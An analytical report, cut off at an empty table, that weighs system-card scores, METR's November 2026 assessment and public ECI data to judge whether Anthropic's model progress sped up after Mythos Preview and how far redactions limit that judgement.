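The position of Opus 4.7 suggests that the gain was specific to Mythos. If Anthropic's research as a whole had doubled its pace over the winter, a smaller model finished in the same month should have benefited too. Opus 4.7 came out too soon to show whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research.

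Anthropic made a similar point about timing in its April system card. The slope up to Mythos Preview could only reflect help from earlier models, and any help from Mythos Preview itself would appear in its successors. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, who attributed those gains to human research done without significant help from AI. It withheld the details as commercially sensitive. Even if the interviewees are right, that doesn't settle whether the acceleration will last, because researchers who make one important discovery may make another. Anthropic wrote in April that it did not know whether the trend would continue.

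### What the next models scored

Anthropic's later system cards give the scores needed to check whether an acceleration lasted or was a single jump. Anthropic refits the whole index for each card, so the same model can have different scores in different cards. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying models as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, respectively, but the Mythos versions have fewer safeguards.

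| Model | June card | July card | September card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.9 | – | – |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 161.3 | 159.5 |
| Opus 5 | – | 162.1 | 160.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 162.0 |

Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, nine weeks after Mythos Preview, and scored 2.4 points more. At the old pace of 13.6 points a year, the expected gain was 2.3 points. Anthropic argued that if Mythos Preview had started a process in which each model speeds up work on the next, Mythos 5 would have been further above the old trend line. But it was above the line by about the same amount as Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that the trend had shifted upwards but kept the same slope.

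This was good evidence against the largest acceleration, a ratio of 4.28. The late slope behind that ratio was 67.4 points a year, which would have given Mythos 5 a score of about 170.5, far above the top of its interval at 165.4. But it was weak evidence against a doubling, because nine weeks is too short to tell a doubled slope from an unchanged one. The late slope behind the ratio of 1.86 was 28.8 points a year, which would have given Mythos 5 a score of about 163.9, well inside the interval.

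Anthropic also compared Mythos 5 with the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview it had tested. If Mythos Preview's score was slightly too high by chance, the true gain was larger than 2.4 points.

Opus 5 followed in July and was the first Opus model above the old trend line, which counts against the idea that the whole gain came from the size of Mythos. Some of the gain had carried over to a smaller family of models, through either a better training method or, as dprkay suspects, learning from Mythos's outputs. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and did not interpret the score as a further change of slope.

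Anthropic's handling of Opus 5 also shows how loosely the rule for which models count as frontier can be applied. Opus 5 scored 162.1, nominally the highest score so far, but Anthropic treated it as a non-frontier model and left it out of the slope ratio. In September, Anthropic called it its previous frontier model. Including or excluding one model has little effect on a long trend, but it could matter more in the period after Mythos Preview, which contained only a handful of models.

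By September the evidence for a single jump was stronger. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, which came twelve weeks after Mythos 5, scored 2.5 points higher. The expected gain over that time was 3.1 points at the old pace and 6.3 at double that pace. Comparing Mythos 5.1 with the June score of Mythos 5 would give a gain of only 0.7 points, because the refit changed the scores.

Adding the two gains gives 4.9 points in just under five months, or about 12 points a year. The expected gain over that period was 5.5 points if growth had returned to the old pace after a single jump, and about 11 if the pace had doubled. If the errors in the scores are independent, the published intervals imply a standard error of roughly 3.2 points for this gain. The result is very close to the single-jump prediction and a little under two standard errors from the doubled slope. Anthropic concluded that the jump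 was "a one-time event" that had moved the whole trend line upwards. That was the better reading of these scores, but a doubled slope remained possible.

None of the June, July or September cards gives a new slope ratio. If there was a single jump and the lead stayed at five months, then by the jump formula the ratio for a breakpoint at Opus 4.6 would have fallen from about 3.6 in April to 2.2 in June and 1.8 in September.

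### Did the tests have enough room?

Tests that are too easy can make a fast trend look like a jump followed by normal progress. One of Anthropic's own tasks, speeding up the training of a small language model, may show this effect. Anthropic reran the test on a fixed processor after finding that earlier results depended on which processor each run happened to get, and some scores rose by more than 40%. In the new results, the average speed-up roughly doubled from 30.8-fold for Opus 4.6 to 60.8-fold for Mythos Preview, but rose only to 69.6-fold for Mythos 5. Opus 5 reached 68.5-fold.

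Anthropic also made a harder version of the test, which starts from code that is already well optimised. On that version, Mythos 5 achieved an 8.4-fold speed-up and Opus 5 a 14.2-fold one, about 70% more. The two models are level on the easier version, perhaps because there was little left to gain, so its results alone look like a jump and then a plateau.

The AECI has the same weakness if most of its benchmarks are too easy for the newest models. The interval for Mythos 5.1 extends 3.8 points below its score and 7.0 above, so the tests give a tighter lower bound than upper bound on the model's capability. If the slope had doubled, Mythos 5.1 would have scored about 168, which is still just inside the interval's upper limit of 169.

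### When jumps repeat

Calling a jump "one-time" predicts that no similar jump will follow soon. If jumps of 5.8 points came every seven months, they would add about 10 points a year to the old pace of 13.6. The company would then be improving about 1.7 times as fast as before, even if every release between jumps followed the old trend. Over a long enough record, the repeated jumps would look like a change of slope.

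Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out in November, seven months after Mythos Preview. On Epoch AI's public index, Fable 5.2 scored 10 points more than Fable 5.1 had in September. If the index's revision added three of those points, as it may have for GPT-6 Astra, the real gain was about 7 points in ten weeks, compared with less than 3 at the public trend of 14 points a year. The margins of error are wide, and the public index isn't on the same scale as the AECI, but we would not expect a result like this from a single jump in April.

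A larger model is a less convincing explanation for the gain in November than for the one in April. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a lower price for the new models than for the 5.1 models and says that they produce output up to 30% faster. Price and speed are only rough guides to size, since a company can also cut its margins or use better chips. Still, the main public evidence that size explained the April gain was that the price was five times as high, and by the same reasoning the lower price in November is evidence against that explanation.

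Anthropic had already expressed some doubt in the September card that described the jump as a one-time event, where it repeated from its August risk report that it was "seeing early signs of potential acceleration". It added that its internal indicators lag, so it would struggle to measure a very recent speed-up. After the November release, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejected Anthropic's judgement that the new model fell short of its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and cited METR's estimate of 1.9 from a few days earlier. METR's fast period begins six months before Mythos Preview and includes internal models, so its estimate has more points after the breakpoint than Anthropic had in April.

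## What did outside evaluators find inside Anthropic?

Anthropic had released too few models since Mythos Preview for its published scores to show whether its progress had sped up permanently. But Anthropic also invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. On 5 November 2026, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

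### How METR carried out the assessment

In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the published evidence for it inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It asked for other kinds of evidence, including leading indicators, which change before the finished models do.

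The new assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny puts METR's team at two and a half full-time equivalents, so the project took a little over half a person-year. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's fuller list of the data, which includes measurements from each stage of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of how a future model would perform. RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.

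METR's access was unusually good but limited. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), Anthropic could also decline requests. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. The dropped check has no direct bearing on the rate of progress, but it means that Anthropic controlled what METR could examine as well as what it could publish.

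METR relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

It isn't obvious which result would have suited Anthropic. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But a doubling would bring it closer to the threshold in its own safety policy, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. METR's staff don't seem to have been looking for a doubling. Mowshowitz says they had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up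 of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How METR got to "about twice as fast"

The public part of the case is a slope ratio on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of

29 / 1.9 ≈ 15.3 points a year

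This is close to the early slopes of 14.8 to 15.7 that Anthropic had published in April.

At 1.9 times the old rate, the twelve months to October 2026 brought as much progress as 22.8 months used to (12 × 1.9), with an interval of 18 to 34 months. Chan and Huamani quote METR's version of this comparison, that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

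Accounts differ on when the slow period starts. In its overall judgement, METR compares the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra describes the comparison as one with the previous twelve months. The starting date makes no difference if the old trend was a straight line, but if Anthropic was already speeding up during 2025, comparing with only the previous twelve months would give a lower ratio of current to earlier pace.

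METR's judgement of "about twice as fast" is separate from the 1.9 figure, which is a one-year average on one index. METR was judging the pace in October 2026, using everything the team saw, including the evidence that Anthropic redacted. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026) specifies in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project shared the judgement.

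METR's informal range of 1.3 to 3 is slightly wider than the statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the 1.9 estimate. The extra evidence evidently did not let METR estimate the rate more precisely than with the AECI alone. The wider range is reasonable because the statistical interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after choosing one method of analysis.

### Which choices change the estimate

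When METR varied the analysis, its central estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Each estimate has its own margin of error, so those at the low end would probably be compatible with no acceleration.

The date at which the line may bend strongly affects the estimate of the new pace. Suppose Anthropic made 22.8 months' worth of progress in the year from October 2025, but kept to its old pace for the first three months. It then made the other 19.8 months' worth in nine months, so the new pace is 2.2 times the old one. If the change came after six months, in April 2026, the same total means the new pace is 2.8 times the old one.

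The estimate also depends on whether the analysis allows for a jump. On METR's line, the index rose 29 points in the year. If 5.8 of those points, the size of Mythos Preview's lead in April, came from a single jump, the remaining 23.2 points are about 1.5 times the old annual gain. dprkay tested this on METR's chart by adding a jump at Mythos Preview and letting the slope change too. The new slope was 1.63 times the slope before Mythos Preview, or 1.69 times if the slope changed ten weeks after the jump, to allow time for the new model to affect research.

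The result also depends on which models are included. Without the Mythos models, dprkay's recent trend is about 2.3 times METR's earlier rate. METR got a ratio of 1.4 when it included models from all developers, but interpreting that result requires a comparison with the public trends.

| Analysis | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| METR's lowest alternative | 1.1 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos Preview plus a new slope | 1.63 |
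| dprkay, the same with a ten-week delay | 1.69 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| Mythos models left out, from dprkay's trend | about 2.3 |
| METR's highest alternative | 2.9 |

All of these ratios are above 1, so the direction of the change is much better established than its size. But they all use scores from the same index, so they aren't independent confirmations.

The level of the index around October 2025 matters especially because it affects both slopes. At 15.3 points a year, the index rose about 24 points in the nineteen months from March 2024. Suppose the tests underrated Anthropic's models by 3 points in October 2025, but not before or since. The true early gain would then be 27 points, or 17.2 a year, and the late gain would be 26 points. The ratio of the late slope to the early one would fall from 1.9 to 1.5. Because the fit uses several models, an error in one of them wouldn't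 be enough to cause this. But a company that began training its models harder for benchmarks in late 2025 could produce this kind of error in all of them.

### What the unreleased models add

METR's chart includes unreleased internal models under names such as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Mowshowitz argues that adding these models rules out the view that progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate, which one could still defend with only the public models.

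The numbers support this, though by a smaller margin than Mowshowitz suggests. METR's bend is at about the release date of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the breakpoints that Anthropic had tried in April, when it gave a ratio of 2.00. If Mythos Preview had been a single jump with a lasting lead of five months, the ratio from that breakpoint should have fallen to about

1 + 5 / 12 ≈ 1.4

by October 2026. METR found 1.9, which corresponds to a lead of nearly eleven months over the old trend. The lead had roughly doubled in half a year, as it should if the pace itself had increased. But the bottom of METR's interval, 1.5, corresponds to a lead of six months, which is hardly more than the jump alone would give.

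This is also why the internal models matter more than their effect on the headline figure suggests. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had given a ratio of about 1.7 in its system card for a recent model in its small Haiku line, and the newest internal models raised it to about 1.9. That change is well within the margin of error. The newest models mainly provide evidence of what happened after Mythos Preview. The released models up to September had gained only about 12 points a year since April, close to the old pace.

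Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 add little information because they are probably versions of models that Anthropic also released. Model 4 is more informative. dprkay thinks it is a Mythos model because of its high score and the usual interval between releases. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days after METR published its assessment, which is consistent with that guess but doesn't confirm it.

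dprkay also points out that Model 3 and the released Claude Opus 5.5 are close to the trend line through the Mythos models. If Model 3 belongs to the Opus family, as dprkay's charts seem to assume, the smaller models had caught up with the Mythos trend. dprkay doubts that learning from Mythos's outputs explains all of this.

The case depends on two or three unreleased models that outsiders can't retest. The error bars are wide, and dprkay allows that the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected. Inconsistent dates could also inflate the ratio. If the chart dated released models by their release but the newest internal model by the end of its training, two months before it could have come out, the 22.8 months of progress would have taken fourteen months instead of twelve, and the ratio would be 1.6.

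dprkay's own conclusion is a compromise. On this view there was a substantial jump at Mythos, the pace for much of 2026 was about 1.5 times the old one, and it reached about twice only recently. METR's data can't exclude that. A jump worth five months, followed by a moderate acceleration that grew stronger, would leave Anthropic about as far ahead of its old trend by October as a steady 1.9 would.

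### Faster at well-specified tasks

Chan and Huamani begin their article by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. METR makes a narrower claim about "well specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade, and warns that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Making a given program run faster is well specified, while deciding which experiment is worth a month of computing power is messy.

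All of METR's slope ratios come from an index, which can only combine tests that have scores. METR's finding therefore doesn't show how fast Anthropic's models are improving at messier work.

The estimate could be too high even on well-specified tasks. EconoTimes mentions two of METR's reasons: Anthropic may have fitted its newer models too closely to the benchmarks, and its earlier growth may have been unusually slow. If such fitting had added 5 points to the newest scores, the late slope would fall from 29 points a year to 24, and the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.6. If Anthropic had been growing slowly before October 2025 because it lagged behind its competitors, the ratio of 1.9 would correctly describe the company but would partly reflect that earlier slow growth.

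METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the estimate could also be too low. This would help explain why the interval extends further above 1.9 than below it.

METR also found no clear bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that conclusion.

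### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

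| Question | Available to readers | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is progress? | The AECI chart, the ratio of 1.9 and its range | Key intermediate measures, and rates for separate stages of training |
| Why is it faster? | METR's judgement, and quotations from researchers with parts removed | Estimates of algorithmic progress, and at least one factor other than AI |
| Will it continue? | METR's finding that there is no clear bottleneck | Details of the bottlenecks it considered, and forecasts for future models |

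The redactions sometimes hide the details a reader would most want to see. dprkay quotes one Anthropic researcher, identified only as L, whose preferred explanation was "[redacted non-AI factor]". Readers learn that a well-informed person disagreed with METR's emphasis on AI, but they can't judge whether L had a good reason.

Readers can take the scores from the public AECI chart and fit their own lines, as dprkay did with help from Claude Opus 5.5. They can also compare the trend with public indexes and test its predictions as Anthropic releases more models. But they can't verify the scores, the selection of benchmarks behind them or the measurements from inside the training process.

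Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR describes it more cautiously. It says that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain about it. Publishing everything would let other people weigh the evidence, but it might not produce a more precise figure, since the people who saw it all still considered anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible.

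### The argument over disclosure

Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is both a commercial and a safety reason. A more efficient training method is valuable to Anthropic because its rivals don't have it. If those rivals learned it, they would also build powerful models sooner, which Amodei had asked the industry to avoid. Either reason would lead to the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which one explains a particular redaction.

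The reason is strongest for details of methods and weaker for summary figures, such as how much faster one stage of training has improved, because competitors can't reproduce an improvement from a percentage alone. Such a figure could still show rivals where the gains are largest and encourage them to look there.

METR accepted the terms but, according to Bot Mutiny, wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Brinsa objects more strongly that "the public got the verdict without the evidence". The worry that edited versions mislead has a precedent. The companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared the public and private versions of the company's August report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

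Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but gives Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation at all, and accepts the redactions if the investigation could not have happened without them. A company that faced demands for full publication might refuse to let evaluators in, and no law mentioned in this debate required Anthropic to admit METR. But because access depends on the company's goodwill, the company can end it when the findings become inconvenient.

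The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Lawmakers could then read the unredacted assessment and whatever else the company knows about its rate of progress. If they kept the technical details confidential, other developers would learn nothing from it, which would meet Anthropic's stated objection. A second group of evaluators with the same access could do a similar job, and would also show whether someone other than METR would reach the same judgement. Amodei's September essay called for outside evaluators inside the leading companies and named METR as a suitable choice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that he supported giving independent evaluators access like that of employees, which is more access than METR had at Anthropic.

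## Do internal rates exceed the published trends when like is compared with like?

Most of the gap between Anthropic's internal rate and the published trend disappears when both are measured on one index, with released models and the same dates. On METR's chart of Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, scores have recently been rising by about 29 points a year, while Epoch AI's public trend rises by 14. These figures don't show that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as the industry, because they use different scales and cover different periods and companies, and only the first includes unreleased models.

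### What has to match

A fair comparison of two growth rates needs the same scale, the same period and the same set of developers. It also has to treat unreleased models the same way on both sides, and date every model by the same event.

The AECI and public scales are closer for older models than one might expect. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists AECI scores from a December post by Anthropic, and the table shows them beside the public scores. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name for the October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

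| Model | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 133 | 134.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140 | 141.8 |
| o1 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 149 | 147.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 174 |

From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, the AECI rose 49.4 points and the public index rose 44, so the same progress looks about 12% faster on Anthropic's scale. But no single factor converts one scale into the other. The AECI rose less than the public index between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet (10 points against 11.8) and more between GPT-4o and o3 (22 against 18.3).

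Anthropic's scale also changes between versions. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, in April 2026 Anthropic accidentally set the updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 instead of the original version, and corrected this nine days later. The two versions are 3 points apart on the AECI. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, the mistake stretched the gap between the updated Sonnet and GPT-5 from 17 points to 20, making every slope 18% too steep. After the correction, Anthropic's published rate for the period before Mythos Preview fell from as much as 15.7 points a year to 13.6. The mistake didn't affect the ratios between slopes, because it stretched them all equally.

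Subtracting scores from different versions of a scale can give a badly wrong growth rate. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) takes the score of 179.4 for Fable 5.2 from Anthropic's December post, but a commenter on the same page found a score of 177.1 in the system card for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model. Anthropic's September card gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 162.0. Subtracting that from 179.4 would give a gain of 17.4 points in ten weeks, or about 90 a year. A change of scale probably accounts for much of this gain, since METR's trend implies fewer than 6 points in that time.

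Pretraining loss, the measure that OpenAI published in November, is even harder to compare with an index. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet o1 is 15.5 points ahead on the AECI, which is more than a year's worth of progress. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that only the shapes of different companies' loss curves can be compared, not their heights, because each company uses its own data and units.

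The choice of period matters because the industry sped up in September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. METR's slow period for Anthropic runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so most of it falls after that date. Using the slower trend of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models as the baseline would make the industry's recent acceleration look much larger than it would using METR's dates.

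The set of developers matters because a frontier drawn across all companies is smoother than any one company's line. Suppose two companies each release one model a year, six months apart, and each new model beats the previous record by 6 points. The shared frontier rises by 6 points every six months, while each company's own line is flat for a year and then jumps by 12 points. The company attracting attention is usually the one that has just taken the lead, and anyone who measures it will tend to find an acceleration because its line has just jumped.

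Unreleased models are ahead of released ones, but this affects the slope only if the lead changes or the series mixes the two. Lifland notes that Anthropic's post mentions an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, which is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, or just under three months ahead at 29 points a year. A series that began with a released model and ended a year later with this internal one would add the whole lead to that year's growth. A true rate of 29 would appear as 35.9, and the ratio to Anthropic's earlier rate would rise from 1.9 to 2.3.

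The same error can occur if a chart dates released models by their release but the newest internal models by the end of their training.

### Anthropic and the frontier on one index

The public index allows a comparison that meets all five conditions, because Epoch AI's September table gives every released model's score and release date. The table below shows the best score each group had reached by the release dates of Claude 3 Opus, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. The second date is close to METR's breakpoint. The rates that follow are this report's calculations from Epoch AI's data, not Epoch AI's own estimates.

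| Best released model | 29 February 2024 | 29 September 2025 | 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 126.51 | 146.93 | 162.48 |
| OpenAI | 126.19 | 150.00 | 161.71 |
| Any developer | 126.51 | 150.00 | 162.48 |

The first period lasted 1.58 years and the second 0.69 years, so Anthropic's two rates are

(146.93 − 126.51) / 1.58 ≈ 12.9 points a year

(162.48 − 146.93) / 0.69 ≈ 22.4 points a year

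Anthropic's slope ratio is 1.7. The best model from any developer improved by 14.8 points a year in the first period and 18.0 in the second, a ratio of 1.2. In the second period, Anthropic was improving about a quarter faster than the frontier.

Part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. It had the best model in February 2024, was 3.1 points behind the frontier by September 2025 and had regained the lead by June 2026. Its rate of improvement was 9.5 points a year higher in the second period than in the first, while the frontier's was 3.2 points a year higher. About a third of Anthropic's increase therefore matched the frontier's, and the rest came from falling behind and then catching up.

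Even the ratio of 1.2 partly reflects Anthropic's own progress, because its model set the record on the last date. OpenAI had the best scores outside Anthropic on all three dates, and its rate of improvement rose from 15.0 to 16.9 points a year, a ratio of 1.1.

### How fragile these slopes are

A slope calculated from two points depends heavily on which points they are. The comparison starts on 29 February 2024, the day Claude 3 Opus set a new record. If it started one day earlier, Anthropic's best model would be Claude Instant, with a score of 121.1. Anthropic's early rate would then be 16.3 points a year, and its ratio would be 1.4 instead of 1.7.

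Changing the end date matters as much. Ending the late period on 13 August 2026, when no released model had yet beaten Claude Fable 5, gives late rates of 17.9 for Anthropic and 14.3 for the frontier. Anthropic's ratio is again 1.4, but the frontier's is just under 1, so the industry no longer shows an acceleration. Measurement error adds to the uncertainty, since the 90% interval for Fable 5's score alone allows a ratio from 1.4 to 2.1 for Anthropic.

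Fitting lines through all the record-setting models makes better use of the data. For Anthropic, a line through the seven records up to 29 September 2025 rises 13.2 points a year, and a line through the next five rises 18.5, which is 1.4 times as fast. For the frontier, the slope increases only 5% between the same periods, from 17.4 to 18.3 points a year. This more strongly supports the same conclusion, that Anthropic sped up and the frontier hardly did. By the second period their slopes were almost equal.

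These data end before the autumn of 2026, which METR's estimate includes. Up to June, at least, the acceleration on Anthropic's internal index was also visible in public data. nostalgebraist likewise notes that the change of pace in late 2025 is visible on the ordinary ECI without any internal models. Before METR added the newest internal models, Anthropic's ratio on the AECI was about 1.7, the same as the simple two-point figure from public scores.

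### Why METR's estimate falls to 1.4

METR made a similar comparison on the AECI. Its main estimate, a ratio of 1.9, uses only Anthropic's models. When it included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to METR, the ratios may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

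If the earlier scores were too low, 1.9 overestimates the acceleration. A company's index can understate its models' capability if, for example, the company tested them with weak scaffolds or on few benchmarks. Underrated models around October 2025 would reduce the early slope and increase the late one. Including other developers' models would partly correct for this, because their scores would keep the fitted line higher at that point. The true acceleration would then be closer to 1.4.

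If other companies tuned their models more to benchmarks, 1.9 may be right and 1.4 too low. Their scores in 2025 would overstate their real ability, making the early slope too steep. For this to happen, the tuning must have been stronger around the breakpoint than before it, because inflating all the scores by the same amount would change their level but not the slope.

The disagreement on the public index depends on whether GPT-5 was really 3.1 points better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. If the two were equally capable, Anthropic's scores would match the frontier's on all three dates, and both ratios would be 1.7.

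METR's time horizons are some evidence for the second reading. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 had the same public ECI, but Opus 4.5's horizon was about 50% longer, so it did better on long software tasks than its ECI would suggest. However, Claude models also tend to be stronger at software than at mathematics, which could explain the difference without any tuning by OpenAI.

### Was Anthropic late to an earlier speed-up?

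nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the gap between Anthropic and the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold only once, in different years, and the frontier isn't now moving at four times its original rate. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic's acceleration was simply the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving later than it did at OpenAI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to help from AI coding agents, which weren't good enough then.

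The public scores only partly fit this explanation. Anthropic got its first jump from reasoning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 141.8 in February 2025, ten weeks after OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7. Anthropic then improved by only 8.6 points a year until September 2025, while the frontier improved by 12.3, so any delay was in scaling up reasoning rather than in adopting it.

Catching up should also end when a company reaches the frontier. Anthropic's rate would then fall to the frontier's, unless the frontier sped up as well. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored five points above the record GPT-6 Astra had set about eight weeks earlier. At 14 points a year, the expected gain was about 2 points. Catching up can't explain a new record that far above the old one, but a single jump doesn't establish a faster trend.

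OpenAI's internal loss curve has prompted a similar debate. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the sudden improvement in early 2026. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described Spud, a model from about March, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas it had accumulated and then used computing power it already had for larger training runs. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation unless there is a better one.

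If gw is right, the steep fall in OpenAI's loss partly makes up for the flat period before it. Research that advances steadily but reaches finished models late also produces a flat period followed by a steep fall. Averaging over both periods would then give a fairer measure of OpenAI's underlying rate. The same applies to Anthropic's public scores, which rose by an average of 15.8 points a year from February 2024 to June 2026, the same rate as the frontier.

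### Converting index points into hours

Forecasters often convert an index score into a METR time horizon, either because an hour is easier to understand than a point or because METR hasn't tested the model. The usual conversion assumes that the logarithm of the horizon h rises in a straight line with the index score C:

ln h = a + k · C

The horizon then doubles every ln 2 / k points. Epoch AI found about 5 points per doubling when it launched the ECI. Starting from GPT-5, with a score of 150 and a horizon of 3.6 hours, this gives

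h ≈ 3.6 · 2^((C − 150) / 5) hours

For GPT-6 Astra, the formula gives 33 hours from its September score of 166 and 50 hours from its revised score of 169. According to reports of METR's November results, such models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, so these estimates are at least reasonable.

The AECI needs its own conversion from points to time horizon. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* estimated a 50% horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. The two models were about 4.5 AECI points apart, which implies roughly 4 points per doubling of the horizon. Applying that figure to Fable 5.2's public score of 174 would give about 230 hours, compared with about 100 at 5 points per doubling.

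### How well the conversion fits

On the AECI, the line for the 50% horizon has an R² above 0.99, so it accounts for over 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Aigazine reports an R² of 0.92 for Epoch AI's public index.

Two quantities that both rise steadily over time can easily have a high R², even when the errors on individual models are large. If the natural logarithms of the horizons have a standard deviation of 2, the typical error is a factor of about 1.8 with an R² of 0.92, and about 1.2 with an R² of 0.99. According to Aigazine, Epoch AI's conversion predicted horizons of 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's later figures were about 6 and 5.3 hours. METR's change of tasks probably explains some of the shortfall, since it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but the conversion also put the two models further apart than METR's results did.

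The number of ECI points per doubling of the time horizon may also change over time. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up in 2024, by 90% on the ECI but only 40% in the time horizon. If both estimates are right, each doubling of the horizon corresponded to about 36% more ECI points after the speed-up than before.

Predictions from the AECI also change when Anthropic revises it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it based that model's score on 11 evaluations instead of the 25 used for earlier launches, and the scores of older models moved slightly. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* refitted the conversion from AECI to time horizon, and Mythos Preview's estimate fell from 40.3 hours to 33.8. The estimate for Opus 4.8 was 20.0 hours.

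All of these 50% horizons are extrapolations beyond the 16 hours that METR's tasks could then measure reliably. The 80% horizon is shorter and easier to check. The statistician's first estimate for Mythos Preview at 80% success was 5.5 hours, but METR then measured 3 hours 6 minutes. Refitting the conversion later lowered the estimate to 4.6 hours.

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview from February or March, while Anthropic's score was for the version it launched in April. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. Some readers concluded from the low result that Mythos Preview was less of an advance than the index suggested, but the result could come from comparing different versions, from an error in the conversion, or both. There is no way to tell without a result for the launch version.

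A converted horizon also applies only to the kind of task METR uses. Naam calculated that horizons converted from the ECI at 80% success were 33 times as long as those OpenAI recorded on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant factor of 33 would leave the doubling time unchanged, so this gap alone doesn't show that growth rates differ.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the frontier side by side

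The table lists the comparable figures. The rates on the public index come from the calculation above, and the doubling times assume 5 points per doubling. A blank cell means there is no figure that can fairly be compared with the others in its row.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | All developers |
|---|---|---|---|
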